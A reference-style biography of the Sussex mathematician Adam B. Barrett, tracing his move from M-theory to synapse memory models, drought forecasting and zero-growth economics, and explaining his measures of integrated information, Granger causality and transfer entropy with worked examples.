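# Adam B. Barrett: career and main works

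## Education, posts and present role

Adam B. Barrett is a mathematician at the University of Sussex, best known for his work on measuring consciousness. He trained in string theory and spent nearly two years modelling synapses, the connections between neurons. Since 2009 he has developed mathematical measures for use on brain recordings. Much of this work grew out of integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is the information a physical system holds as a whole, beyond what its parts hold separately. As of 2026 Barrett is Associate Professor in Machine Learning and Data Science and a deputy director of the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science. He has also published on drought forecasting and on whether a capitalist economy can stay stable without growth.

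### From string theory to the brain

Barrett studied mathematics at St John's College, Cambridge, from 1999 to 2003. His *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to late 2018, lists first-class results in all three undergraduate years and a distinction in Part III of the Mathematical Tripos, a further year at master's level. In 2003 he began a doctorate in theoretical physics at Sussex under Andre Lukas. He followed Lukas to Oxford the next year and finished the doctorate at Balliol College in 2006 with a thesis titled *M-theory on Manifolds with G2 Holonomy*.

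Barrett was lead author of three papers on M-theory, all in *Physical Review D*. M-theory is a proposed theory of all the forces of nature. It needs eleven dimensions of space and time, and the several versions of string theory are limiting cases of it. Only four dimensions are visible, so physicists suppose that the other seven are curled up too tightly to detect. Their shape determines which particles and forces appear in the visible world. Manifolds with G2 holonomy are seven-dimensional shapes that preserve the minimum amount of supersymmetry, a conjectured symmetry between matter particles and force carriers. The first of the three papers, written with Lukas in 2005, classified a set of these manifolds. The other two, from 2006, dealt with spaces that have singularities, where the geometry stops being smooth.

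He then left string theory. In *Spotlight on Dr Adam Barrett*, a University of Sussex interview from his years as a research fellow, he explained that the field had attracted him because it addressed fundamental questions, but that by the end of his doctorate he saw "a sort of brick wall" in the direction it was taking. Mathematicians, meanwhile, were in demand in biology, and the physical basis of the self and of consciousness seemed to him a comparably big question. Very few people were working on it, so he took a post on learning and memory and used the time to read the little that had been written on consciousness. He gave this account roughly a decade later, and it may make his path look more direct than it was, though it does fit the sequence of his posts.

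Barrett held the learning and memory post at the University of Edinburgh, in the Institute for Adaptive and Neural Computation, from March 2007 to December 2008. He worked with Mark van Rossum on a project whose chief investigator was the neuroscientist Richard Morris, and produced mathematical models of how synapses store memories. He kept some interest in physics, and one of his talks at Edinburgh in 2007 was on the beauty and the beast of string theory.

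### Sussex, from 2009

In June 2009 Barrett returned to Sussex as a postdoctoral researcher in Anil Seth's laboratory. According to his *About me*, Seth is Professor of Cognitive and Computational Neuroscience and director of the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science, and wrote the popular book *Being You* (2021). The centre, then called the Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science, was just starting up when Barrett arrived. The university dates the centre's founding to 2010.

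Seth and Barrett published their first joint paper in 2009. Its lead author was Lionel Barnett, a research fellow in informatics at Sussex who applies information theory to recordings of neural activity. The paper was about Granger causality, a statistical measure of how much the past of one signal improves the prediction of a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past allows. The three have worked together since. Pedro Mediano, a computer scientist at Imperial College London who studies information and complexity, wrote his first paper with Barrett and Seth, a comparison of measures of integrated information that appeared as a preprint in 2018. He has co-authored most of Barrett's information-theoretic papers since then.

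From October 2013 to September 2018 Barrett held a fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. The fellowship, titled "Explaining Consciousness as Neural Dynamical Complexity", was worth £326,765, and he held it at 60 per cent of full-time hours. From January to August 2014 he was also a visiting fellow at the University of Milan in the laboratory of Marcello Massimini, a neuroscientist who studies how the brain's response to stimulation differs between waking, sleep and coma. During the same years Barrett supervised the doctorate of Michael Schartner, with whom he analysed brain recordings from anaesthesia, sleep and psychedelic states. From 2015 he led the centre's theory and modelling group.

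When the fellowship ended, he moved to the Department of Physics and Astronomy, where he joined the Data Intensive Science Centre. His principal investigator there was the astronomer Seb Oliver.

Barrett joined the permanent faculty after October 2018, and probably after May 2020, but the exact date is not published. The last entry on his CV is the data science post, which he took up in October 2018, and the May 2020 version of a paper on drought still lists him in Oliver's centre. His first faculty title was Lecturer, which appears on an older page of his website, *Dr Adam B. Barrett*. He had been promoted to Senior Lecturer by April 2024, when the university's list of AI researchers, *Dr Adam Barrett*, gave him that title, but the date of the promotion is not published either.

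Barrett's later move from Senior Lecturer to Associate Professor changed only his title. Under the University of Sussex's *Academic job titles update* (2024), all Senior Lecturers and Readers became Associate Professors on 1 January 2025, at the same grade, unless they chose to keep the old title. The centre's staff page, the University of Sussex's *People*, listed Barrett as Senior Lecturer in May 2025, and the AI group's page still did in August 2026, although his official university profile listed him as Associate Professor by July 2026.

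The same staff page is the earliest known evidence of his deputy directorship. He held the role by May 2025, but it is unclear when he started. He shares it with Jenny Bosten from psychology, Sarah Sawyer from philosophy and James Stone from the medical school, according to the University of Sussex's *Our research*, and the four serve under Seth. The current version of Barrett's website lists two courses he teaches, Algorithmic Data Science and Fundamentals of Machine Learning.

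### Droughts and economies without growth

Barrett's work outside neuroscience uses much the same mathematics. The drought project came out of his time with Oliver. Kenya's National Drought Management Authority monitors a satellite index of vegetation, which rates an area's current greenness from 0, the lowest value on record for that week of the year, to 100, the highest. When the three-month average falls below 35, the authority starts a rapid food security assessment and can draw on a contingency fund. By then the damage may already have begun. In *Forecasting vegetation condition for drought early warning systems in pastoral communities*, which appeared in a journal in 2020, Barrett, Duivenvoorden and colleagues (2019) tried to predict the alert from the index's own history. One of their two methods was linear autoregression, which estimates a future value as a weighted sum of recent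 ones and also underlies Granger causality. Four weeks ahead, the forecasts correctly predicted about 89% of alerts, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. At six weeks the figures were 81% and 6%. Some of this accuracy comes from overlap, because a twelve-week average four weeks from now includes eight weeks of data already in hand. But the autoregressive forecast had about half the error of assuming that the index would stay where it was, so the method does add information.

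Barrett came to economics by a similar route. He had applied Granger causality, a tool from econometrics, to the brain, and he told the Sussex interviewer that methods for modelling the brain as a complex system might in turn be useful to economists. His 2018 paper examined the fear that an economy which runs on interest-bearing debt must collapse if growth ends. He built a model on the ideas of Hyman Minsky, an American economist who held that prosperity produces crises by encouraging reckless borrowing and lending. He ran the model with productivity either rising by 2% a year or flat, and counted a run as unstable if its fluctuations grew until the economy collapsed. He wrote in The Conversation's *How capitalism without growth could build a more stable economy* that the zero-growth runs were, if anything, more likely to remain stable, and that how sharply businesses changed their debt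 in response to ups and downs mattered far more. Workers also received a larger share of income without growth, but Hakner (2017) noted in *No-growth economy could mean fewer crashes and higher wages, study shows* that large falls in employment became more frequent.

That model used only totals for the whole economy, so it could not represent individual firms. Terry-Doyle and Barrett (2025), in *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model*, replaced the totals with separate households, firms and banks that trade, hire, lend and go bankrupt in each simulated quarter. They again compared 2% productivity growth with none. Without growth, output was steadier, unemployment was lower and wages took a larger share, but crises were more frequent and more severe, and firms were more likely to default during them. These results are less favourable to zero growth than those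 of 2018, and they qualify the claim that ending growth would make an economy more stable. Terry-Doyle and Barrett left out government to study market instability alone, so the model does not include public spending that might soften the crises.

### Mutual information, IIT and Φ

Barrett's consciousness research rests on a quantity called mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Suppose a coin lands out of sight and a friend who can see it calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between coin and call is 1 bit. If the friend ignores the coin and guesses, it is 0. A friend who is wrong one time in ten, at random, falls in between, though not where one might expect. Information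 theorists write the uncertainty of a variable X as H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of its possible values. After the call, one face of the coin has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The call has therefore supplied only 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In general,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The quantity is the same in both directions: the coin carries as much information about the call as the call does about the coin.

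The same calculation can be applied to one system at two moments, which leads to the idea of integration. Two lamps, for example, can each be on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. If each lamp keeps its state from one moment to the next, the present state of the pair gives 2 bits of information about its next state. Each lamp gives 1 bit about its own next state, so subtracting the parts from the whole leaves 0 bits. If the lamps instead swap states at every step, the pair still gives 2 bits about its next state, but each lamp alone gives none about its own, because its next state depends entirely on the other lamp. Subtracting the parts from the whole then leaves 2 bits.

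IIT links this kind of surplus to experience. It starts from two features of conscious life, which the University of Sussex's *Theory, modelling and data analysis* calls integration and differentiation. Each conscious scene is unified, and each person can have a vast range of different scenes. A digital camera's sensor is highly differentiated, since its millions of pixels can form an enormous number of pictures, but it isn't integrated, because each pixel works independently of the others. According to IIT, such a sensor has no consciousness as a whole, however many pixels it has, while a brain, whose regions constantly affect one another, has a great deal.

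Φ (phi) is IIT's measure of the amount of consciousness. Roughly, it is the information lost when a system is divided into parts and the parts are treated separately, using the division that loses the least. In *Be careful what you measure*, on NeuroBanter, Seth writes about his work with Barrett and describes the target as the information the whole system produces beyond the total from its separate parts. He also notes that some people call IIT the most important development in consciousness science, while others find it too abstruse and impossible to test. Part of the difficulty is that Tononi and his colleagues have changed the formula for Φ more than once, and different versions can give different values for the same system.

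## Models of synapses and memory at Edinburgh

Before he studied whole brains, Barrett worked at Edinburgh with Mark van Rossum, using mutual information to study the synapses of a single neuron. Van Rossum builds models of synaptic plasticity, the change in strength of connections between neurons that probably underlies learning and memory. Many such models put no limit on how strong or weak a synapse can become to store memories. Real synapses have limits, and some experiments suggest that their strength jumps between a few fixed levels, perhaps only two. Barrett and van Rossum first asked how much those limits reduce the memory that synapses can store.

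### Learning against forgetting

Synapses with only a few levels of strength overwrite old memories as they store new ones. If a synapse can only be weak or strong, storing a new pattern means switching some synapses, and each switch may erase part of an older pattern. The more readily synapses switch, the stronger a new memory is at first and the sooner later memories erase it.

Modellers usually measure the strength of a memory by its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared difference between a neuron's average responses to stored and new patterns, divided by the random variation in those responses. With limited synapses, this ratio decays as the memory ages, so modellers judge a learning rule by both its initial ratio and its speed of decay. Improving one usually worsens the other, and the two measures do not determine the best balance. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*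 (2008), Barrett and van Rossum replaced them with a single measure, the total number of bits that the synapses store.

Their model neuron has n inputs. At each time step it receives a pattern in which each input is high with probability p and low otherwise. An input may strengthen its synapse if it is high or weaken it if it is low, each with a probability that the learning rule sets. The neuron's output is the sum of its inputs, weighted by the strengths of their synapses. Learning a pattern shifts the synapses towards it, so the pattern later produces a larger output, on average, than one the neuron has never received.

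The test mixes old and new patterns in equal numbers and classes a pattern as old if the output exceeds a threshold. If a fraction r of the answers are wrong, the output carries

I = 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

bits about whether the pattern is old. This is the same calculation as for the friend calling the coin. However strong a memory is, it can never supply more than one bit. Adding up the bits for patterns of every age and dividing by n gives the information per synapse. A rule that forgets quickly contributes a few large terms to the sum and a rule that forgets slowly contributes many small ones, so the two become comparable.

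### Synapses with two levels

Let f₊ be the probability that a weak synapse strengthens at a high input, and f₋ the probability that a strong one weakens at a low input. For a neuron with few synapses, Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses*, a preprint of the same work, derived the information per synapse as

I = (pq / π ln 2) × f₊² f₋² / [k³(2 − k)],

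where q = 1 − p and k = p f₊ + q f₋. The quantity k is the share of a memory's signal that each later pattern erases.

Suppose one input in a hundred is high, so p = 0.01. If synapses switch at every opportunity, f₊, f₋ and k are all 1. Each pattern then erases the previous one, and a synapse stores about 0.0045 bits. If f₋ drops to 0.02 while f₊ stays at 1, k falls to about 0.03. A memory then survives for dozens of steps, and a synapse stores about 0.035 bits, nearly eight times as much.

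That second setting is close to optimal. For p below 0.11, the optimal rule strengthens a synapse at every high input and weakens it at a low input with probability about 2p. For p from 0.11 to 0.5, switching at every opportunity is best, even though the neuron then retains only the latest pattern. The information per synapse peaks at 0.115 bits when half the inputs are high.

The rule for sparse patterns also predicts what proportion of synapses should be weak. Suppose p = 0.01, and 2,000 synapses are weak and 1,000 strong. At each step about 20 of the weak ones receive a high input and strengthen. Nearly all the strong ones receive a low input, and 2% of these, also about 20, weaken. The weak share therefore stays at two thirds. In experiments it was about 80%. Barrett and van Rossum considered this close, but the prediction holds only for sparse patterns and few synapses. With many synapses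 the same theory predicts an even split.

When there are few synapses, total capacity grows in proportion to their number, n. Beyond a critical number, recent memories are already close to the one-bit ceiling, so making them stronger achieves little. It is then better for only a small fraction of the synapses to learn each pattern, so that memories last longer. Total capacity still grows, but only as the square root of n, so four times as many synapses store twice as much.

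Barrett and van Rossum suggested that biology keeps neurons near the critical number of synapses because synapses use a lot of energy. For p = 0.005, they put that number close to the roughly 10,000 synapses on a neuron in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming memories of events. Their estimate looks high, because equating their formulas for few and for many synapses puts the crossover nearer 1,000. At 10,000, each synapse would store only about a third of the information it could store in a small set. They also suggested that each branch of the neuron might compute separately. The relevant number would then be the several hundred synapses on a branch, which fits better. Nobody had good estimates of p or of the number of levels, so neither comparison was a strict test.

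They also compared two-level synapses with synapses of continuous, unlimited strength, which store at most about 0.11 bits each in the same test. Two-level synapses match that when half the inputs are high and there are few synapses. With very sparse patterns they store at most about 0.034 bits each, and less when there are many synapses. Adding levels raises capacity up to a limit when there are many synapses, but makes almost no difference when there are few.

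Barrett and van Rossum acknowledged that the single score can be higher for a huge number of barely detectable memories than for a few reliable ones, even though an animal may need the reliable ones. They replied that many neurons working on the same task could pool their faint traces.

### Tags and proteins

In the 2008 model, synapses do not affect one another, and a change lasts until later patterns overwrite it. In recordings from slices of hippocampus, however, a one-second burst of high-frequency stimulation strengthens synapses for about three hours. Three bursts, ten minutes apart, strengthen them by a similar amount, but the change outlasts a typical eight-hour experiment if the cell can make new proteins. The change from a single burst also becomes lasting if other synapses on the same neuron receive the three bursts shortly before or after.

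Neuroscientists explain this by synaptic tagging and capture. The weak burst leaves a molecular tag on the synapse, and strong stimulation elsewhere makes the cell produce proteins that any tagged synapse can capture. Barrett, Billings and colleagues (2009) modelled this process with six states in *State Based Model of Long-Term Potentiation and Synaptic Tagging and Capture*. Synapses move between the states at random, and strong states have twice the strength of weak ones. Van Rossum and Richard Morris were co-authors, and Morris had published on tagging with Frey in 1997.

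| State | Strength | Average stay without stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak basal | 1 | 1 hour |
| Strong basal | 2 | 15 minutes |
| Early depressed (tagged) | 1 | 1 hour |
| Early potentiated (tagged) | 2 | 1 hour |
| Late depressed | 1 | about 7 days |
| Late potentiated | 2 | about 7 days |

A weak burst immediately moves a synapse from the weak basal state to the strong basal state. Over the next few minutes, a transition to the early potentiated state becomes possible, and the synapse will probably undergo it. The transition rate peaks ten minutes after the burst. Once in the early potentiated state, the synapse has a tag. If nothing else happens, it returns to the strong basal state after about an hour and to the weak basal state soon afterwards. Across a population of such synapses, the strengthening fades in about three hours.

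If other synapses on the neuron receive strong stimulation half an hour after the weak burst, the second of the three strong bursts starts protein production. For a time, every tagged synapse on the neuron can then enter a late state. The weakly stimulated synapse still has its tag, so it becomes late potentiated and stays strong for days. Some of its neighbours have already lost their tags and cannot use the proteins. This is why, in the model as in the experiments, a weak burst leaves a smaller lasting change when it comes before strong stimulation than when it comes after.

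Barrett and colleagues chose the transition rates to match the slice recordings. For instance, the two basal rates keep 80% of unstimulated synapses weak, which is the experimental figure and close to the 2008 theory's result. The model therefore reproduces early and late strengthening and weakening, and tagging in either order, mostly because it was fitted to the data. It also accounts for how a new change can be erased. Low-frequency stimulation three minutes after a weak burst cancels the strengthening because most synapses are still in the strong basal state and can easily weaken. After fifteen minutes, most have reached the early potentiated state, and the same stimulation has little effect.

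One prediction beyond the fitted data was that random variation between repeated trials should increase during early strengthening and decrease during early weakening and both late phases. The team tried to analyse this kind of variation in recordings by Roger Redondo, but there were too many other sources of noise.

The model omits most of the biochemistry, changes on the sending side of the synapse, and competition for scarce proteins. It also treats all of a neuron's synapses as equally close to where the proteins are made. It represents each type of stimulation as a preset change in the rates, so it cannot predict the effect of a new type. In a rival model published three weeks earlier, in *Tag-Trigger-Consolidation* (Clopath, Ziegler and colleagues, 2008), the chance of a tag instead depends on the frequency of the incoming signals and the voltage of the receiving neuron, and protein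 production starts once enough synapses have tags. The six-state model is simpler, which suits its intended use in simulations of large networks.

### Soft and hard limits

*Soft-bound Synaptic Plasticity Increases Storage Capacity* (van Rossum, Shippi and Barrett, 2012), the third paper, appeared when Barrett was already at Sussex. It returned to the storage question of 2008, now for synapses whose strength varies continuously, and compared soft bounds with hard bounds. Experiments had shown that strong synapses are harder to strengthen than weak ones. Modellers call this a soft bound because the resistance to change limits strength without a cut-off. Many models instead use hard bounds, under which every step has the same size until the synapse reaches a fixed minimum or maximum.

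Under their hard rule, a high input adds a fixed amount a to a synapse's strength w, a low input subtracts a, and w stays between 0 and 1. Under their soft rule, a high input still adds a, but a low input subtracts b × w, so stronger synapses lose more. Strength then settles around a/b, where gains and losses cancel. The test was again to tell old patterns from new ones, with high and low inputs equally likely.

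The first measure was information per synapse. Under the soft rule, a new memory has a signal-to-noise ratio of nb, which decays in proportion to e^(−bt) as t further patterns arrive. With a larger b, the memory starts stronger and fades faster, but the total ratio over all ages is always n. For faint memories, each unit of the ratio contributes 1/(4π ln 2) bits, so each synapse stores 0.1148 bits, about 18% more than the 0.0968 bits under the hard rule. Both figures assume very small steps. With larger steps, recent memories approach the limit of one bit, which reduces the information stored per synapse. At a starting ratio of 10, the soft rule stores 78% of its maximum.

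Very faint memories are easily lost in other noise, so van Rossum and colleagues also counted how many recent patterns stay above a threshold signal-to-noise ratio, T. With the best step size, the soft rule keeps n/(eT) patterns, where e is about 2.72. For 1,000 synapses and a threshold of 30, roughly what reliable recall in a network requires, the soft rule keeps about 12 patterns and the hard rule about 10.

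They had no simple explanation for the gap, but suspected that hard limits distort the spread of strengths after each change, which speeds up forgetting. The hard rule is also fragile because it needs strengthening and weakening to balance exactly, while an imbalance under the soft rule only shifts the average strength. Several other soft rules did equally well, and none did better. Both rules work well only if the average input and the average effective strength are near zero, which a neuron could achieve through sparse patterns and inhibition.

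The result appeared to contradict earlier work. Fusi and Abbott had argued in 2007 that balanced hard limits are better for long-lasting memories in synapses with discrete levels. Van Rossum and colleagues replied that the argument does not apply to synapses with continuous strengths. Van Rossum and Billings had also reported in 2009 that soft limits shorten memory. That study used the same average step size for both rules, which puts soft limits at a disadvantage, whereas the 2012 paper used the best step size for each.

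### Later models

*Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021), a review, still describes memory performance by two quantities, the initial strength of a memory and its lifetime, rather than by the single score. Keeping them separate leaves open how to weigh one against the other, which may differ between animals or tasks, whereas adding up bits fixes the weighting automatically.

The 2008 paper left open the challenge of finding a model with limited synapses whose capacity grew faster than the square root of the number of synapses; its authors knew of none. In *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses*, Feng and Brunel (2024) found a modest improvement in a related setting, a network that recalls whole patterns. Their synapses have a continuous strength that drifts towards one of two preferred values between inputs. When half the neurons are active in each pattern, the number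 of patterns the network can store grows roughly as the square root of its size, and slightly faster if the drift is neither too weak nor too strong.

The gain comes from the lasting effect of earlier inputs. The two-level synapses of 2008 are Markovian, meaning that their next state depends only on the present state and input. In Feng and Brunel's model, earlier inputs can leave two synapses near the same preferred value slightly different, which affects how easily each will switch. Even when Feng and Brunel recorded only whether each synapse was high or low, the signal-to-noise ratio could exceed the upper limit for Markovian two-level synapses. They cite the 2009 tagging model when explaining how synaptic changes become permanent, and note that their own synapses, unlike those in real neurons, do not share proteins.

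## Measuring integrated information in data

Barrett could calculate information exactly in the synapse models because he had chosen their rules. Researchers working with brain recordings don't have such rules. They have fluctuating signals of limited length, and must use the statistics of those signals to estimate how much information a brain integrates. Much of Barrett's work at Sussex has been about how to make and interpret these estimates.

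### Granger causality and transfer entropy

His first joint paper with Barnett and Seth dealt with a simpler quantity, the influence of one signal on another. Neuroscientists already had two measures of it. Granger causality compares the errors of two linear regressions that predict a signal X, one without the past of a signal Y and one with it:

F = ln(V₁ / V₂),

where V₁ is the variance of the errors without Y and V₂ the variance with Y. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, compares uncertainties instead:

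T = H(X | past of X) − H(X | past of X and past of Y).

Researchers had noticed the resemblance, but nobody had worked out the exact relation. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that F = 2T when the signals are Gaussian, meaning that their joint values follow a bell-shaped distribution. The proof uses the fact that the entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance V:

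H = ½ ln V + ½ ln(2πe).

The uncertainty that remains about X, given the past, is the entropy of the regression errors, so T is the difference between two such entropies. The constant cancels, which leaves T = ½ ln(V₁ / V₂), or half of F. If adding Y halves the error variance, F is ln 2, about 0.69, and T is about 0.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The past of Y has then supplied half a bit of information. The proof also covers groups of signals, with the variance replaced by the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix, a measure of their joint spread.

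The equivalence was useful because transfer entropy is hard to estimate directly. The calculation requires the joint probabilities of several signals at several moments, and the obvious way to estimate them, sorting the values into bins and counting, often fails to converge on the right answer. Barnett and colleagues also knew of no general formula for how far an estimate would stray from zero by chance, so real effects were hard to tell from noise. A regression needs only variances and covariances, and statisticians have long known how F behaves in large samples when Y has no influence. A neuroscientist who treats the data as Gaussian can therefore fit two regressions, test the result and halve it to get the transfer entropy. Researchers still rely on the equivalence. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026), for example, uses it to extend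 a result about Granger causality to transfer entropy.

Barrett, Barnett and Seth argued in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) that transfer entropy's sensitivity to nonlinear relations, which had led some researchers to prefer it, is no advantage with Gaussian data. A Gaussian process whose statistics stay constant over time must be linear, so there are no nonlinear relations for the two regressions to miss. But checking whether data are Gaussian is hard with many signals and a short recording. A high value of either measure also doesn't prove that Y physically affects X. Barnett and colleagues noted that establishing this requires disturbing the system and observing what happens.

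### Φ from recorded signals

The same property of Gaussian variables made it practical to estimate integrated information. The version of Φ that David Balduzzi and Tononi published in 2008 measures how much a system's present state reveals about its previous state, assuming all previous states were equally likely. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, explained why researchers could rarely apply it to a brain. A voltage can take any value, and no probability distribution makes every value on an unlimited scale equally likely. The formula also requires the probability of every transition between states, which researchers can get only from the system's full rules or by observing it in every state many times. Even thirty cells that are each on or off have more than a billion joint states. The system must also be Markovian, because otherwise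 a single past state does not determine the probabilities of what follows.

Barrett and Seth replaced the hypothetical past with the actual one, using the states that the system visits during the recording and how often it visits them. For a system X divided into parts A and B, with a prime marking the state a fixed time earlier, they calculated

φ = I(X′; X) − I(A′; A) − I(B′; B).

As with the two lamps, φ is the information that the state of the whole system gives about its own later state, minus the sum of the information that the state of each part gives about its own later state. Φ is the value of φ at the system's weakest division. To find that division, they divided the φ of each split by the smaller of the two parts' entropies and chose the split with the lowest result. Without this normalisation, the weakest division would nearly always separate one element from all the others, because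 one element cannot carry much information.

Barrett and Seth defined two versions of the measure. The empirical version, Φ_E, uses mutual information. For Gaussian signals it can be calculated directly from the covariances, but for other signals it requires estimating whole probability distributions, which usually takes more data than is available. The autoregressive version, Φ_AR, replaces each mutual information with a measure of how well a linear regression links the earlier and later states. The two versions are equal for Gaussian signals. For other signals, Φ_AR is not strictly an amount of information, but it still shows how much better the whole predicts than its parts do, and the calculation remains just as simple.

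Barrett and Seth tested the measures on simulated networks of eight nodes. At each step, a node's new value was a weighted sum of its inputs plus random noise. When every connection had a strength of 0.25, a one-way chain had a Φ of 0.032 nats. Joining its ends into a ring doubled this to 0.065, because any division of a ring cuts at least two connections. A ring with connections in both directions reached 0.128. Shortcuts across the ring barely increased Φ, and a fully connected network with the same total input per node had a Φ of only 0.080. An automated search for the wiring with the highest Φ found an irregular network that reached 0.250 with no more connections than the two-way ring.

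For most of these networks, 3,000 time steps of simulated data were enough for a stable estimate. Replacing the Gaussian noise with strongly skewed noise hardly changed Φ_AR. But the estimate was unreliable for one ring with shortcuts. Two ways of dividing it had nearly the same normalised score, 0.0213 and 0.0218, but their values of φ were 0.127 and 0.097, so small sampling errors could switch the result from one value to the other. Six of ten simulated recordings gave roughly the right answer with 3,000 time steps, and only four of ten with 10,000. In another network, Φ jumped as Barrett and Seth gradually weakened a single connection. They took this as a reason to doubt that Φ is a physical property of a system, and Barrett later developed this doubt.

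Using the actual past also changed what Φ means. The 2008 version partly describes what a system could do, whereas the new measures describe what it does during the recording. Barrett and Seth compared this with William James's view of consciousness as a process. On most of their test networks, the older and newer approaches gave similar values. An adapted version of the older measure gave 0.131 for the two-way ring, close to their 0.128. But for the irregular network from the search, it gave only half their value, because the two measures were based on different divisions of the network.

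### Negative values

A more serious problem was that φ can fall below zero. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, gave a simple example. Two bits never change and always match, so the pair is either 00 or 11, with equal probability. The pair's present state reveals its next state completely, which is worth 1 bit. Each bit also reveals its own next state, again worth 1 bit. The formula therefore gives

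1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit.

A system with no interaction at all should score zero, and it is hard to say what negative integration would be.

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed adding back the mutual information between the parts' final states. The two bits share 1 bit, so the total becomes zero. For signals with constant statistics, the corrected formula equals stochastic interaction, a measure that the mathematician Nihat Ay had introduced earlier and that Barrett and Seth had mentioned as an alternative in 2011. It is never negative, but it can overstate integration. Suppose that two bits start at 00 and then jump together, at random, to 00 or 11. Their past state doesn't help predict the outcome, yet the corrected formula gives 1 bit because it counts the shared noise as integration. Tegmark considered it debatable whether that was wrong.

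In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) defended a different reading of the original formula, as the information that the parts hold only jointly minus the information that they duplicate. A positive result then means that the whole predicts better than the separate parts. A negative result means that duplication outweighs joint information, but it does not rule out integration. This reading explains the sign, but the difference between the two quantities does not show the size of either.

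### Separating redundancy from synergy

To measure the two separately, Barrett and his colleagues drew on partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010. It divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: redundant information, which is available from either source; synergistic information, which is available only from both together; and the information unique to each source. For example, if a lamp is on exactly when two switches are in different positions, the position of one switch gives no information about the lamp, but the positions of both determine whether it is on. All the information is therefore synergistic.

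This scheme allows only one target, but a changing system has several parts in the future as well as in the past. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues extended the scheme in a preprint, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021), and a later journal paper, *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2025). Barrett was the senior author, listed last, on both papers, and Seth was a co-author. In their framework, each of the four kinds of information in the past can turn into any of the four in the future, which makes sixteen pieces, or atoms.

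In Tegmark's example only one atom is above zero: 1 bit that is redundant both before and after. The whole contains this bit once, but each part contains it too, so the formula subtracts it twice. In general, the whole-minus-sum formula adds up the synergistic atoms and the information that moves between the parts, then subtracts the information that stays redundant. It turns negative when the redundancy is larger than everything else. The remedy is to add the redundancy back once:

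Φ_R = I(X′; X) − I(A′; A) − I(B′; B) + R.

A simple estimate of R is the smallest of the four mutual informations between either part's earlier state and either part's later state. It is based on a definition of redundancy that Barrett had proposed earlier. For Tegmark's unchanging bits, all four equal 1, so Φ_R = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. For the bits that jump together at random, all four are zero, and so is Φ_R. The revision therefore also avoids the fault in Tegmark's correction.

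The difference between the two measures can reverse a conclusion. Mediano and colleagues simulated whole-brain activity, linking regions according to a map of human anatomical connections, and gradually strengthened the links. Near the strength at which the model best matches recordings from awake people, the original measure fell sharply below zero, while Φ_R rose to a peak.

The framework also distinguishes systems that have the same Φ. In three examples, each with two binary elements, the original formula gives exactly 1 bit:

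- One element copies the other's previous value, and the other is random. Information moves from one part to the other.
- One element is on exactly when the two previously differed, and the other is random. Synergistic information becomes unique to one part.
- Both elements are random, except that a matching pair stays matching and a differing pair stays differing. The information is synergistic throughout.

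In the matching example, transfer entropy is zero in both directions and neither element predicts its own future, although the pair together carries information forward. Transfer entropy can also be high for reasons other than transfer, because it combines four atoms and only one of them is information that simply moves from one signal to the other. In data from 40 healthy people watching the film *Fantasia*, transfer entropy was higher from breathing to heart rate than in the reverse direction, but pure transfer did not differ significantly. Most of the difference came from information that breathing and heart rate carried only jointly. For Gaussian signals, Granger causality is twice the transfer entropy, so it mixes the same four atoms.

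### Six measures compared

By 2018 several alternatives to the 2011 measures existed, but most had been tested little on networks of more than two nodes. Mediano, Seth and Barrett compared six measures on the same simulated systems, all with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. They looked for measures that reflect both integration and segregation. Such a measure should rise as the connections between nodes get stronger, and fall as the nodes receive more of the same noise, which makes them behave alike. They considered only divisions into equal halves, to avoid the problem of normalisation.

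| Measure | What it quantifies | Behaviour in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Information lost by splitting the system | Erratic, and negative when nodes are strongly correlated |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting the system | Mostly follows shared noise |
| Integrated synergy | Information about the future that only the parts together provide | Reflects both integration and segregation |
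| Decoder-based Φ | Accuracy lost when decoding the past without the links between parts | Reflects both integration and segregation |
| Geometric Φ | Distance from the closest model without links between parts | Mostly follows connection strength |
| Causal density | Average transfer entropy between parts | Reflects both integration and segregation |

The measures disagreed even on a system of two nodes, each of which influenced itself and the other with a strength of 0.4. As the noise in the two nodes became more alike, stochastic interaction grew without limit and geometric Φ did not change. Integrated synergy, decoder-based Φ and causal density fell to zero, and whole-minus-sum Φ became negative.

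The rankings were more consistent across measures for six networks of eight nodes each. The fully connected network came last on every measure, and the one-way ring came first on most. In 2011 the one-way ring had scored only half as much as the two-way ring. The reversal is largely due to a change in scaling. In 2011 every connection in both rings had a strength of 0.25, so nodes in the two-way ring received twice the total input. In the later study all networks had the same overall strength, so each connection in the one-way ring was twice as strong as in the two-way ring. A ranking of networks by integrated information therefore depends partly on what the modeller holds constant. The rankings also bore little relation to the complexity of the wiring. Four of the quantities tended to be lower for networks with a stronger "small-world" structure, a mixture of tight local clusters and short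 paths that many researchers associate with brains.

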